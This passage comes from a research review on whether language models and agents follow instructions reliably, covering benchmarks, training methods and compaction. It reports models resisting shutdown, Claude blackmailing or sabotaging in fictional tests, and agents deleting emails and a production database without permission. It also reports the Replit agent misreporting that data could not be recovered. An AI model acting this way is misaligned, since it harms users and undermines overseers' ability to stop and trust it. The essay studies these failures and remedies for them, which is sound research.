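Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that models lack dispositions, since the tests may be unsuitable for models. Rating oneself on a questionnaire is also very different from following an instruction. But reversed items would be useful in compliance tests too. Suppose a model uses bullet points in 95% of its answers when a user asks for them and in 60% when a user forbids them. A test with only the request would measure 95% compliance. Testing both versions shows that the instruction changes the model's behaviour by only 35 percentage points, and that much of the apparent compliance is habit. Huang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by withholding the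 rule.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found more stability. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steer a simulated drone, prioritise emergency patients and invest money. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers scored its decisions from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive). Comparing decisions at the same rated danger distinguishes a model that accepts risks from one that fails to detect them.

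The models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in the patient and investment tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious model in both but the most aggressive in the drone task, which lowered that task's correlation with each of the others to 0.33. The other five models kept the same order in all three tasks.

Leaving out a model that doesn't fit, after seeing the results, makes any pattern look stronger. But if the rankings were random, five models would rank in the same order on all three tasks only once in 14,400 tries, or about once in 2,400 if the researchers could have dropped any one of the six. The consistency is therefore probably real for those five.

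The implications for compliance are less clear, because nobody told the models how cautious to be. The study's other measure, risk sensitivity, is a closer parallel. It measures how strongly a model's decisions change as the rated danger rises, much as compliance depends on how strongly the output changes with the instruction. The models' ranking on risk sensitivity changed across tasks. A model may therefore lean consistently towards caution but respond unevenly to differences in danger.

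#### How much comes from the assigned character?

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps its character when instructed to adopt another. They gave five models five personas each, such as an empathetic or a corporate assistant. The 25 combinations answered questions from Reddit and judged one another's answers for kindness. The researchers attribute 79% of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

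The percentages support that conclusion less than they appear to. The 21% is the variance between the models' average scores, and the 79% is everything else, including any tendency for a persona to affect one model more than another. If the 25 scores were randomly reassigned, about 17% of the variance would still fall between models on average. The 21% would be stronger evidence of differences between models if each persona affected every model about equally, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether it did.

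A separate test without personas gives somewhat better evidence of stability. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked kindest of five models on three sets of questions, though Grok 4 moved between second and fourth.

A large persona effect may be a sign of reliable compliance. The persona is an instruction in the system prompt, so a model whose manner changes when the prompt changes is doing what its operator asked. A model that consistently follows such instructions can therefore vary widely in a trait such as kindness from one persona to another.

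#### Traits that hold during a conversation

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested whether traits persist as a conversation develops. They inserted ten earlier exchanges in which the assistant had sometimes helped with harmful requests and sometimes refused, then had the model choose whether to help with new harmful requests. GPT-4's choices did not depend on the earlier answers, while the older model davinci tended to mirror them.

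GPT-4 was less steady about telling the truth. Its answers became less consistent after a run of untruthful ones, and with longer runs it began to match them. The same model can resist its apparent past behaviour on one trait and copy it on another. Camassa and Shiller found similar variation in compliance: Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to inserted lapses depended heavily on the instruction's content. Both results give reason to doubt that one measurement of stability can cover every instruction a model receives.

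### The dispute over shutdown instructions

Instructions sometimes conflict. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models failed to allow a shutdown that would interrupt their work, even when instructed to allow it. In its test, a model partway through a series of maths problems receives a warning that requesting the next problem will shut it down, so it cannot both allow the shutdown and finish its task.

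Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times with each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning.

| What the instructions said about a shutdown | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply with it | 84% |
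| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with the added news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The last two versions also clearly told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped without requesting one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with each of those two versions. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request arrived after they had finished the maths. Gemini did so in 1,000 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, though only for that prompt in that test.

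The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the failures to confusion about which of two instructions had priority. On this view, the failures are little evidence that models have a desire to survive, because such a desire should not disappear when someone clarifies which instruction comes first.

Palisade's researchers agree that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. They dispute that clearer wording completely solves the problem, because in their own tests some models still failed to allow the shutdown. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than its own.

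Other critics argue that the successful wording shows only that current models give an explicit priority rule more weight than finishing the job. On this view, the tendency to finish would remain and could affect behaviour in situations that no rule covers.

The rates fit both accounts. They show that Gemini can put the shutdown instruction first, but didn't always do so when the instructions didn't say what took priority. They don't measure how strong the competing tendency is.

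The rise from 84% to 100% also differs from the wording gaps in the WISE test, because the third version added a rule about which instruction should take priority. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been attempts to follow the other instruction. That would be a problem for any test that scores instructions one at a time, because a model with a strong general tendency to comply could score lower on one instruction by following another.

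### Do compliance tests predict compliance in use?

Gemini's written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. This happened in 33% of the failures with no advance instruction about a shutdown, and in 89% of the failures (about 14% of all runs) when the prompt said to allow the shutdown.

If a model treats a shutdown message as a puzzle to get around, a test will understate its compliance in ordinary work. But the researchers examined the reasoning only in runs that failed. Models may have treated the message as a puzzle just as often in runs that succeeded, and then this would not explain the failures.

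Tests could also overstate compliance, because a model that recognises a test may follow its instructions more carefully than it would follow an ordinary request. Many compliance tests are easy to recognise, since few people ask for a summary with no commas and exactly three highlighted titles.

A researcher could measure the effect of recognizing a test by putting the same instruction in a realistic setting and an obviously artificial one, then scoring both with the same checker. If compliance were equal, recognition would matter little for that instruction. *EigenBench* avoids part of the problem by using real questions from people and not telling the models that anyone will judge their answers.

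Even if no model could tell it was being tested, a test of one kind of instruction would predict compliance in real use only as well as compliance with that kind predicts compliance with others. Among the best eight models in *IFMTBench*, translation ranks correlate at 0.65 with IFEval ranks and 0.55 with IFBench ranks, so the two benchmarks account for about 42% and 30% of the variance in translation ranks, respectively. A company choosing between leading models for translation would do better to test them on its own documents than to rely on either benchmark.

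### When refusal is the right response

A model that obeys every instruction and a model that obeys only legitimate ones behave the same way until someone makes a request they should refuse. A test of pure obedience would count GPT-4's steady refusals in the 2024 study as failures, but they are evidence of a stable disposition to distinguish between requests.

Refusing an instruction can be justified even when following it would do no harm. One type of question in *Inverse IFEval* contains a mistake that the model should point out. For example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they will assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. A model that picks one of them gets no credit. The version of Qwen3 235B that reasons before answering scored only 6% on such questions in English, compared with 80% on requests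 for code without comments. The benchmark's overall score therefore combines how often a model follows odd requests with how often it challenges faulty ones.

Averaging compliance over legitimate and harmful requests can make a well-behaved model look erratic. If one model complies with 95% of legitimate requests and 5% of harmful ones, and another complies with 95% of both, their compliance rates on an equal mixture are 50% and 95%. Yet the first model is just as predictable as the second, and far safer. Reporting the rates for legitimate and harmful requests separately makes this clear.

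Researchers also have to decide which requests are legitimate before they see the answers, or they could excuse any failure as a justified refusal. They should classify a request the same way when only its wording changes. If a model refuses a harmful request in one phrasing and grants it in another with the same meaning, its behaviour is unstable, and the refusals are no longer good evidence of a general disposition.

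## Can training make compliance less dependent on wording and context?

Developers can train a model on more kinds of instruction, more wordings and longer conversations. The model may then learn a general tendency to comply, or just a longer list of associations between particular prompts and compliant responses. Researchers can't tell which from the training examples alone.

### Why training can teach a narrow rule

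Suppose a developer teaches word limits by reinforcement learning, and every training prompt ends with "Answer using exactly N words." A checker awards 1 for the right length and 0 for any other. Training pushes the model towards a higher average over all M prompts:

average reward = (reward on prompt 1 + reward on prompt 2 + … + reward on prompt M) ÷ M

A model could earn the maximum reward either by giving users whatever length they ask for or by writing N words whenever the phrase "exactly N words" appears. Both rules produce the same answers to every training prompt, so the reward can't favour either. They produce different answers only when a user requests a length in other words, such as "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". The same problem arises with Don and Van, who agree on every sum of numbers below 57.

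A general rule of following an instruction however it is worded has some advantages over a narrower rule, even when both earn the same reward. The model has already learned from text that different sentences can mean the same thing, and training on one wording changes weights that the model also uses for others. Adding a second template also means that a rule tied only to the first no longer earns full reward. But a rule that covers only those two templates still would, so each new wording excludes some narrow rules but not all of them.

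Training can tie a model's compliance to particular numbers as well as particular phrases. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model, on the test's constraints but with different values. For example, training prompts set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences, while test prompts set a maximum of 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

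### Training on paraphrases

The most direct way to make a model less dependent on one phrasing is to train it on many. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) tried this with a robot controller of under a billion parameters. The training tasks used only 40 instructions, so the developers wrote 20 paraphrases of each and substituted one at random 80% of the time. Without the paraphrases, the controller scored 12.3 points lower on reworded commands, but its scores on six disturbances unrelated to language didn't change. The paraphrases evidently helped with wording specifically.

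Li and colleagues found that paraphrases sharply lowered the success of the controller OpenVLA, and they recommend the same remedy. Because any extra training might improve a controller, they trained a second copy for the same number of steps on only the original sentences. They also kept some paraphrases out of training for the test.

Li and colleagues also checked that the retrained controller had not become steadier by ignoring instructions. When they gave it the wrong instruction, it completed the scene's usual task in under 3% of attempts.

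Paraphrases used for training need careful checking, because machine-written ones sometimes change the task. A model trained on those learns to do a different task from the one requested.

A chatbot can also become less sensitive to wording without training on paraphrases. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-tuned one. On reworded IFEval prompts, the reasoning model's accuracy dropped notably, while the merged model's accuracy was 1.01 times what it had been on the original prompts. That ratio compares two averages, so the merged model may still pass some prompts in only one of their wordings. But the result suggests that instruction tuning had already produced some general ability to handle rewording, and that merging transferred it.

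### Constraints the model has never practised

A developer can make a model stable under paraphrase by training it on thousands of phrasings of the same few constraints. Constraints that never appear in training are a harder test. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench around 58 of them, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 real user requests. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval.

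The researchers then tested whether training could close the gap. They wrote 29 more constraints, added IFEval's 25, and used reinforcement learning with rewards from a checker. The model wrote 16 answers to each training prompt, and training made the ones that passed more likely. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B. In AlpacaEval 2, a model judges the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

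| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from the checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from the checker and a quality model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is good evidence that learning spread beyond the practised constraints, though only partially. Training eliminated 59% of the model's failures on IFEval, whose constraints it had practised, and 26% of its failures on IFBench. The new constraints also overlapped with the training, because the researchers had designed the training set to cover skills that IFBench tests, such as counting and copying.

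The variety of constraints in training mattered more than practice on the older test, IFEval. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training set raised IFEval scores but changed IFBench scores less. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with a maximum of three, even though no test prompt had more than three.

IFEval scores fell most when training left out length or keyword constraints entirely, and hardly changed when it left out letter-case or format constraints. The lack of change may not show transfer from other categories, because the model already met 83% of the letter-case constraints and 94% of the format constraints before this training, so it had less to learn. The drop in scores without length or keyword practice fits the view that compliance consists partly of separate skills.

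Reasoning may help models follow unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three base models to reason before answering. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7 on IFBench and the instruction-tuned version scored 45.9, although the base version did slightly worse on IFEval. The Llama and OLMo base models also scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions on IFBench. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the base models also had a different starting point and were allowed much longer outputs.

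*VerIF* (2025) added a model judge so that the reward could also cover constraints a program can't check. Its training data covered five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Scores improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that weren't in the training data, but improved more on those that were. Leaving out the judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%.

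#### What the training cost

The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third when the reward came only from the checker. In the published example of an extreme case, the prompt contained a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, including "interview" five times. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not address the maths problem.

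Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by only one or two points, so the model had lost little ability. It had learned to give the constraint priority over the task. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers without seeing the constraints, it also preferred those the model had written before the training.

To restore some balance, the researchers added a second model that scores how well an answer serves the user. With V for the checker's reward and S for the quality score, the combined reward was

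V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

A compliant answer that the checker scores 1 now earns 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. This change recovered most of the lost quality, as the last row of the table shows, but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the team's typical run, so longer training might have kept more of the gain. Even so, some of the original gain probably came from following instructions at the expense of the task.

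### Sampling several answers and selecting one

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to make models more reliable on the close variants in IFEval++. They tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, but the signals they used were barely better than guessing. They also tried further training. The most effective method was to sample several answers and keep one that passed, which allowed Qwen3-4B to overtake the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

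Selecting from several sampled answers works well here because many failures vary from run to run. It especially raises scores that require every variant to pass. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten prompts, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. With three attempts at each, its chance of passing a given prompt at least once rises to 99.9%, and its chance of doing so on all ten rises to 99%. Selection needs only one success among the samples, whereas training has to change the model's behaviour on wordings it hasn't seen, and prediction can only warn that an answer may fail.

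It also needs a reliable way to recognise that success. This experiment counted any passing answer as a success, which is equivalent to having a perfect checker. Suppose instead that a model complies 80% of the time, and a judge accepts every compliant answer but also 30% of the violations. Then 93% of the accepted answers comply (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.06)). More attempts can't raise that figure, because the judge accepts the same share of violations each time.

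Using a checker to select among a model's answers does not change the model's weights. By Lewis's test, a disposition requires an intrinsic property that causes the response, so the model is no more disposed to comply than before. The whole system is more disposed to comply if the checker is a permanent part of it, much as Handfield and Bird's reactor is safe in a way that the uranium alone is not. A customer who buys the system can rely on its higher compliance rate, but a developer who builds a different product around the same model can't.

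Training can give the model some of the benefit of selecting among answers. The reinforcement learning in IFBench is a form of selection because it samples answers and reinforces those that pass. Pyatkin and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They took these answers from five other models and used a checker to sort them into passes and failures. When both methods started from the same version of Tülu, reinforcement learning reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of about four prompts. Practice on its own answers clearly helped the model with familiar constraints, but this comparison gives little sign of an advantage on new ones.

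### Training for conversations and conflicts

A model can also learn to comply only in the kind of conversation it was trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this with a three-turn format, in which a user makes a request, the assistant answers, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single requests, three-turn conversations, or a mixture of both.

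| Training data | Single request, IFEval constraints | Single request, IFBench constraints | Three turns, IFEval constraints | Three turns, IFBench constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Three-turn conversations | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training on conversations raised compliance with familiar constraints in conversations by 5 points, but lowered compliance on single requests by more than that. It didn't improve compliance with new constraints, even in three-turn conversations. Training on the mixture gave the best scores on new constraints in both formats, which again suggests that varied training helps more than training that closely matches the test.

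These results don't show how to stop compliance from fading, because the constraint always comes in the last message. To train a model to keep following a rule, developers would have to state the rule early and reward the model for following it many turns later, in conversations of varied length and content. *Found in Conversation* trained for correct solutions to split tasks, not for following a rule over fifty turns.

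Training on conflicts between instruction sources can also teach a model narrow rules. If the system prompt always forbids something and the user always asks for it, a model could get full reward either by putting the system prompt first or by following the stricter instruction. A model that learned the second rule would fail when a developer permits something and a web page it has opened forbids it, because it would obey the web page. Training on both kinds of conflict would distinguish the two rules, as swapping the sources does in a test.

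The reward also has to depend on what the model ends up doing. Models often correctly identify which instruction should take priority and then fail to follow it, so teaching them to recite the ranking would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Teaching the reasons

Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent that learns a company plans to shut it down has the chance to blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways Anthropic could prevent such actions. Its tests measure harmful conduct, not compliance with ordinary instructions, but the comparison is directly relevant to how far the effects of training spread.

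The first training set had about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, each with a response that avoided the harmful act. Other training sets used responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation, or conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

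| Added training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set had surprisingly little effect, given that every response in it was correct. We would expect this if the examples fitted many rules and the model learned one that covered only some of the test cases. Explanations may narrow the choice of rule by specifying which features of the situation matter.

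Claude rewrote each response in the advice set to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the advice format alone left the rate of harmful actions at 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the quality of the reasoning.

In a separate automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't improve the results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a test can therefore leave the wider problem in place and make the test useless for detecting it.

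Other kinds of broader training material also helped. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of constitution training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also varied the setting of some safety training by adding more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Scores on the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same.

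Some dependence on wording remained. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. After constitution training, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model with one settled set of values should answer both questions the same way.

Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out a research team's priorities, so this is a broad judgement about training in practice, whereas Kutasov and colleagues measured how particular training sets affected results on particular tests.

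Lindsey's account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on cases like the test generalised poorly, and they warn that their evaluations can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey cites recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, although Anthropic had used the broader methods in production since Claude Opus 4.5. Those methods can improve behaviour on one audit and still fail in situations that neither the training nor the audit covered. The accounts would conflict only if Lindsey's team had repeated the advice or constitution training and found no benefit on the audits where Kutasov and colleagues saw one.

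## What does unreliable compliance mean for the safety of agents?

When a chatbot exceeds a word limit, the user can discard the answer and ask again. An agent sends emails, runs commands and deletes files, so its mistakes can be much harder to undo. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work, and each step is another chance to break a rule. Many of its safety rules are prohibitions that a user states once at the start, such as "don't delete anything until I approve". As the run continues, that instruction moves further back in the context or drops out of it. In some tests, models broke certain prohibitions more often late in a session.

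### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and failures at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If an agent breaks a rule at one in 1,000 steps on average, and failures are independent, its chance of breaking the rule at least once is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, it would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 steps. The calculation should include only steps where the agent could break the rule, which may be just a few dozen for a ban on deleting files.

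Real failures are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In each row of this table, the average chance of a violation is 0.1% per step.

| Where failures occur | Chance per step | Violation within 100 steps | Violation within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.1% throughout | 10% | 63% |
| In certain wordings | 1% for one wording in ten, otherwise zero | 6% | 10% |
| Late in the run | Zero for 900 steps, then 1% | 0% | 63% |

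If failures cluster in one wording out of ten, fewer long runs contain a violation than if failures were spread evenly across wordings, but a user who happens to choose that wording will almost certainly see one. A tester who tried only the other nine would find no problem.

Late failures are the hardest to catch with short tests. A developer could run 1,000 tests of 100 steps each and see no violations. If the violation rate were the same at every step, we could then be 95% confident that the risk of a violation in a 1,000-step run was below 3%, but in the late-failure example that risk is 63%.

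OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It reports that training for this skill led to a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

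This is direct evidence from OpenAI that forgetting instructions can be a safety problem and that training can help. But OpenAI published no failure rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. "Remembering" is also ambiguous, since models in earlier studies could often repeat a rule they had just broken. Because OpenAI added monitoring at around the same time, the absence of serious incidents after access resumed doesn't show how much the training contributed.

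### The email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox, the agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails.

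Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox, but TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the instruction, so the model could have given this answer even if the original was no longer in its context. The reply therefore does not rule out her explanation.

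#### Why didn't the stop messages work?

Yue sent her later messages while the agent was already deleting, so compaction cannot explain why they had no effect. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

The harness may be the cause. OpenClaw ended a run immediately if a message consisted only of a recognised stop word. The tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* show that the earlier list included "stop", "abort" and "wait", but none of Yue's three messages matched an entry. In a release numbered 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that".

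A message that didn't match went into a queue. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), which appears to copy OpenClaw's documentation from that January, new messages waited by default until the current run finished. If Yue was using the default, the model couldn't have read her messages in time to obey them. Her settings are unknown, so the model may instead have received the messages and ignored them. OpenClaw has since changed the default so that new messages reach a task already running.

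If the queue was the cause, the fault was in a few lines of ordinary code that didn't recognize some wordings of a stop request, not in the model. A message containing only "stop" would probably have worked, as commenters pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

#### Recreating the failure

A single incident can't show how often compaction leads to unauthorised deletions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions.

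In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The rule requiring approval remained in the summary in 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). These rates are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each with five ways of telling the agent to continue.

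When the user restated the rule right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. If a missing rule were the only problem, the number should have fallen to about zero, where it was before compaction. The summary itself may have caused some of the remaining failures. In one published session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, which would conflict with a restated rule. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text and can change what appears settled and how cautious the agent should be.

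### Which instructions survive compaction?

Summaries tend to keep what the agent is making and lose the rules about how to make it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model judge checked whether each of 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction was in the next summary.

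| What the instruction concerned | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to avoid or leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions, including other kinds | 19% |

An agent that loses a description of the product can often recover it from the files it has already written, but it has no other source for a rule that was stated only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because each summary builds on the last. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, including a ban on using the internet. The summaries lacked an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

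A benchmark that scores only the finished work could easily miss this. For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed with how early the harness compacted the context. But the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain all of it.

Estimates of how many instructions survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that 17% survived on average, compared with 81% in the real sessions. They mostly tested smaller open models and inserted a single instruction at the start of a very long context, often one made by joining unrelated conversations. Many of the instructions in the real sessions described the product, and summaries usually keep those details. Developers therefore can't assume a general survival rate and need to test their own harness with their own rules.

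#### From a lost rule to a broken one

Losing a rule is harmful only if the agent then does what the rule forbade. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs.

To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had three model judges look for it in 81 of the summaries. Violations occurred in none of the 18 runs whose summaries kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 whose summaries omitted it. In a separate test, restoring the rule to a summary that lacked it cut the violation rate from 60% to zero.

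The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. On company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. These failures count against the agent as a whole, but they are weak evidence of whether GLM is disposed to comply with a rule it can read. Chen's summaries were unusually short. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, violations fell from 28% to 7%, so the 30% rate may be too high for harnesses that write long summaries.

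### Breaking a rule that is still there

The Replit incident of July 2025 seems to have had a different cause. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

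Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent later admitted running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked in response to empty queries. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Vanlightly notes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because models are poor at predicting their own compliance and there is no reason to think they explain past failures much better. The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback. However, SFist (2025) reports that the agent cited a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If it still had that directive when it deleted the database, either the directive had no effect or the agent set it aside to try to fix an apparent fault, and the public accounts don't show which.

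Experiments with robots show more clearly that agents can break rules they still have access to. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a simulated robot arm in 32 tasks, each with an obstacle that the prompt told them not to touch. An agent running GPT-6 Astra with a store of learned skills avoided moving the obstacle in only 34.4% of runs. In one example, the agent acknowledged a wine bottle in its reasoning and then planned a route straight through it.

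In some of these runs, the agent seems to have followed habit rather than the rule. When the obstacle stood next to the target, giving the agent skills learned in scenes without obstacles lowered how often it avoided collisions from 50.6% to 19.4%. Part of the drop may be because a less skilled agent gets near the obstacle less often.

| Case | Most likely cause | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
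| Yue's original instruction | Absent after compaction | The evidence is mostly her own account |
| Yue's stop messages | Absent, because they were waiting in a queue | Her settings are unknown |
| Replit's code freeze | Present, but unused or outweighed | The agent's explanation is unreliable |
| The robot's obstacle | Present, but outweighed by the task or a habit | The agent may have been unable to plan a safe route |

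### Which remedies address which failures?

Restoring missing text can't do much when a rule is already in the model's context but is given too little weight. The table compares five remedies by the kind of failure they address.

| Remedy | Rule absent | Rule present but unused | Rule outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rule | Helps if the reminder comes after compaction | Often helps | Sometimes helps |
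| Storing the rule outside the conversation | Helps if the harness puts it back | Helps a little | Helps little |
| Shortening the run | Helps if it avoids compaction | Probably helps | Helps little |
| Requiring approval in software | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Enforcing a limit outside the model | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The last two remedies work only for actions that the software covers.

**Repeating and storing rules.** It is safer for the harness to repeat rules than for the user to do it, because the user has to know when the agent has lost one. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts rules from the conversation, keeps them in a separate list and adds them to every summary. With the tool, over 90% of rules survived, and models chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of two-choice questions. The harness in *Avalon-M1* (2026) similarly places each agent's mandate ahead of the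 summary.

Chen's version, which also puts the exact rule back after each compaction, eliminated violations in all seven models. It added only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Putting the rule in a system message that the harness never compacts worked equally well, but ordinary users can't always do this. In the inbox test, 13 of the 100 sessions still had unapproved deletions after a reminder, so a perfect score on short, clear-cut requests may not carry over to messier work.

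The harness can only store rules it can quote, which excludes expectations the user never stated. A stored rule also needs updating when the user changes it, or the harness will keep enforcing the old version. The rule is still only text, so a later message can undermine it. In Chen's test, violations rose from zero to 17% when a later message falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn the rule.

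Dividing 1,000 steps into ten runs of 100 doesn't reduce the risk if every step is equally likely to cause a violation. The chance of at least one violation is still 63%. But it removes the risk in the example where failures begin after step 900. Summaries also tend to keep more rules when the context is shorter. In one set of tool-use tasks, about 90% of rules survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, and fewer did as the context grew. But a new run usually needs a summary of the previous one, and that summary can lose rules in the same way.

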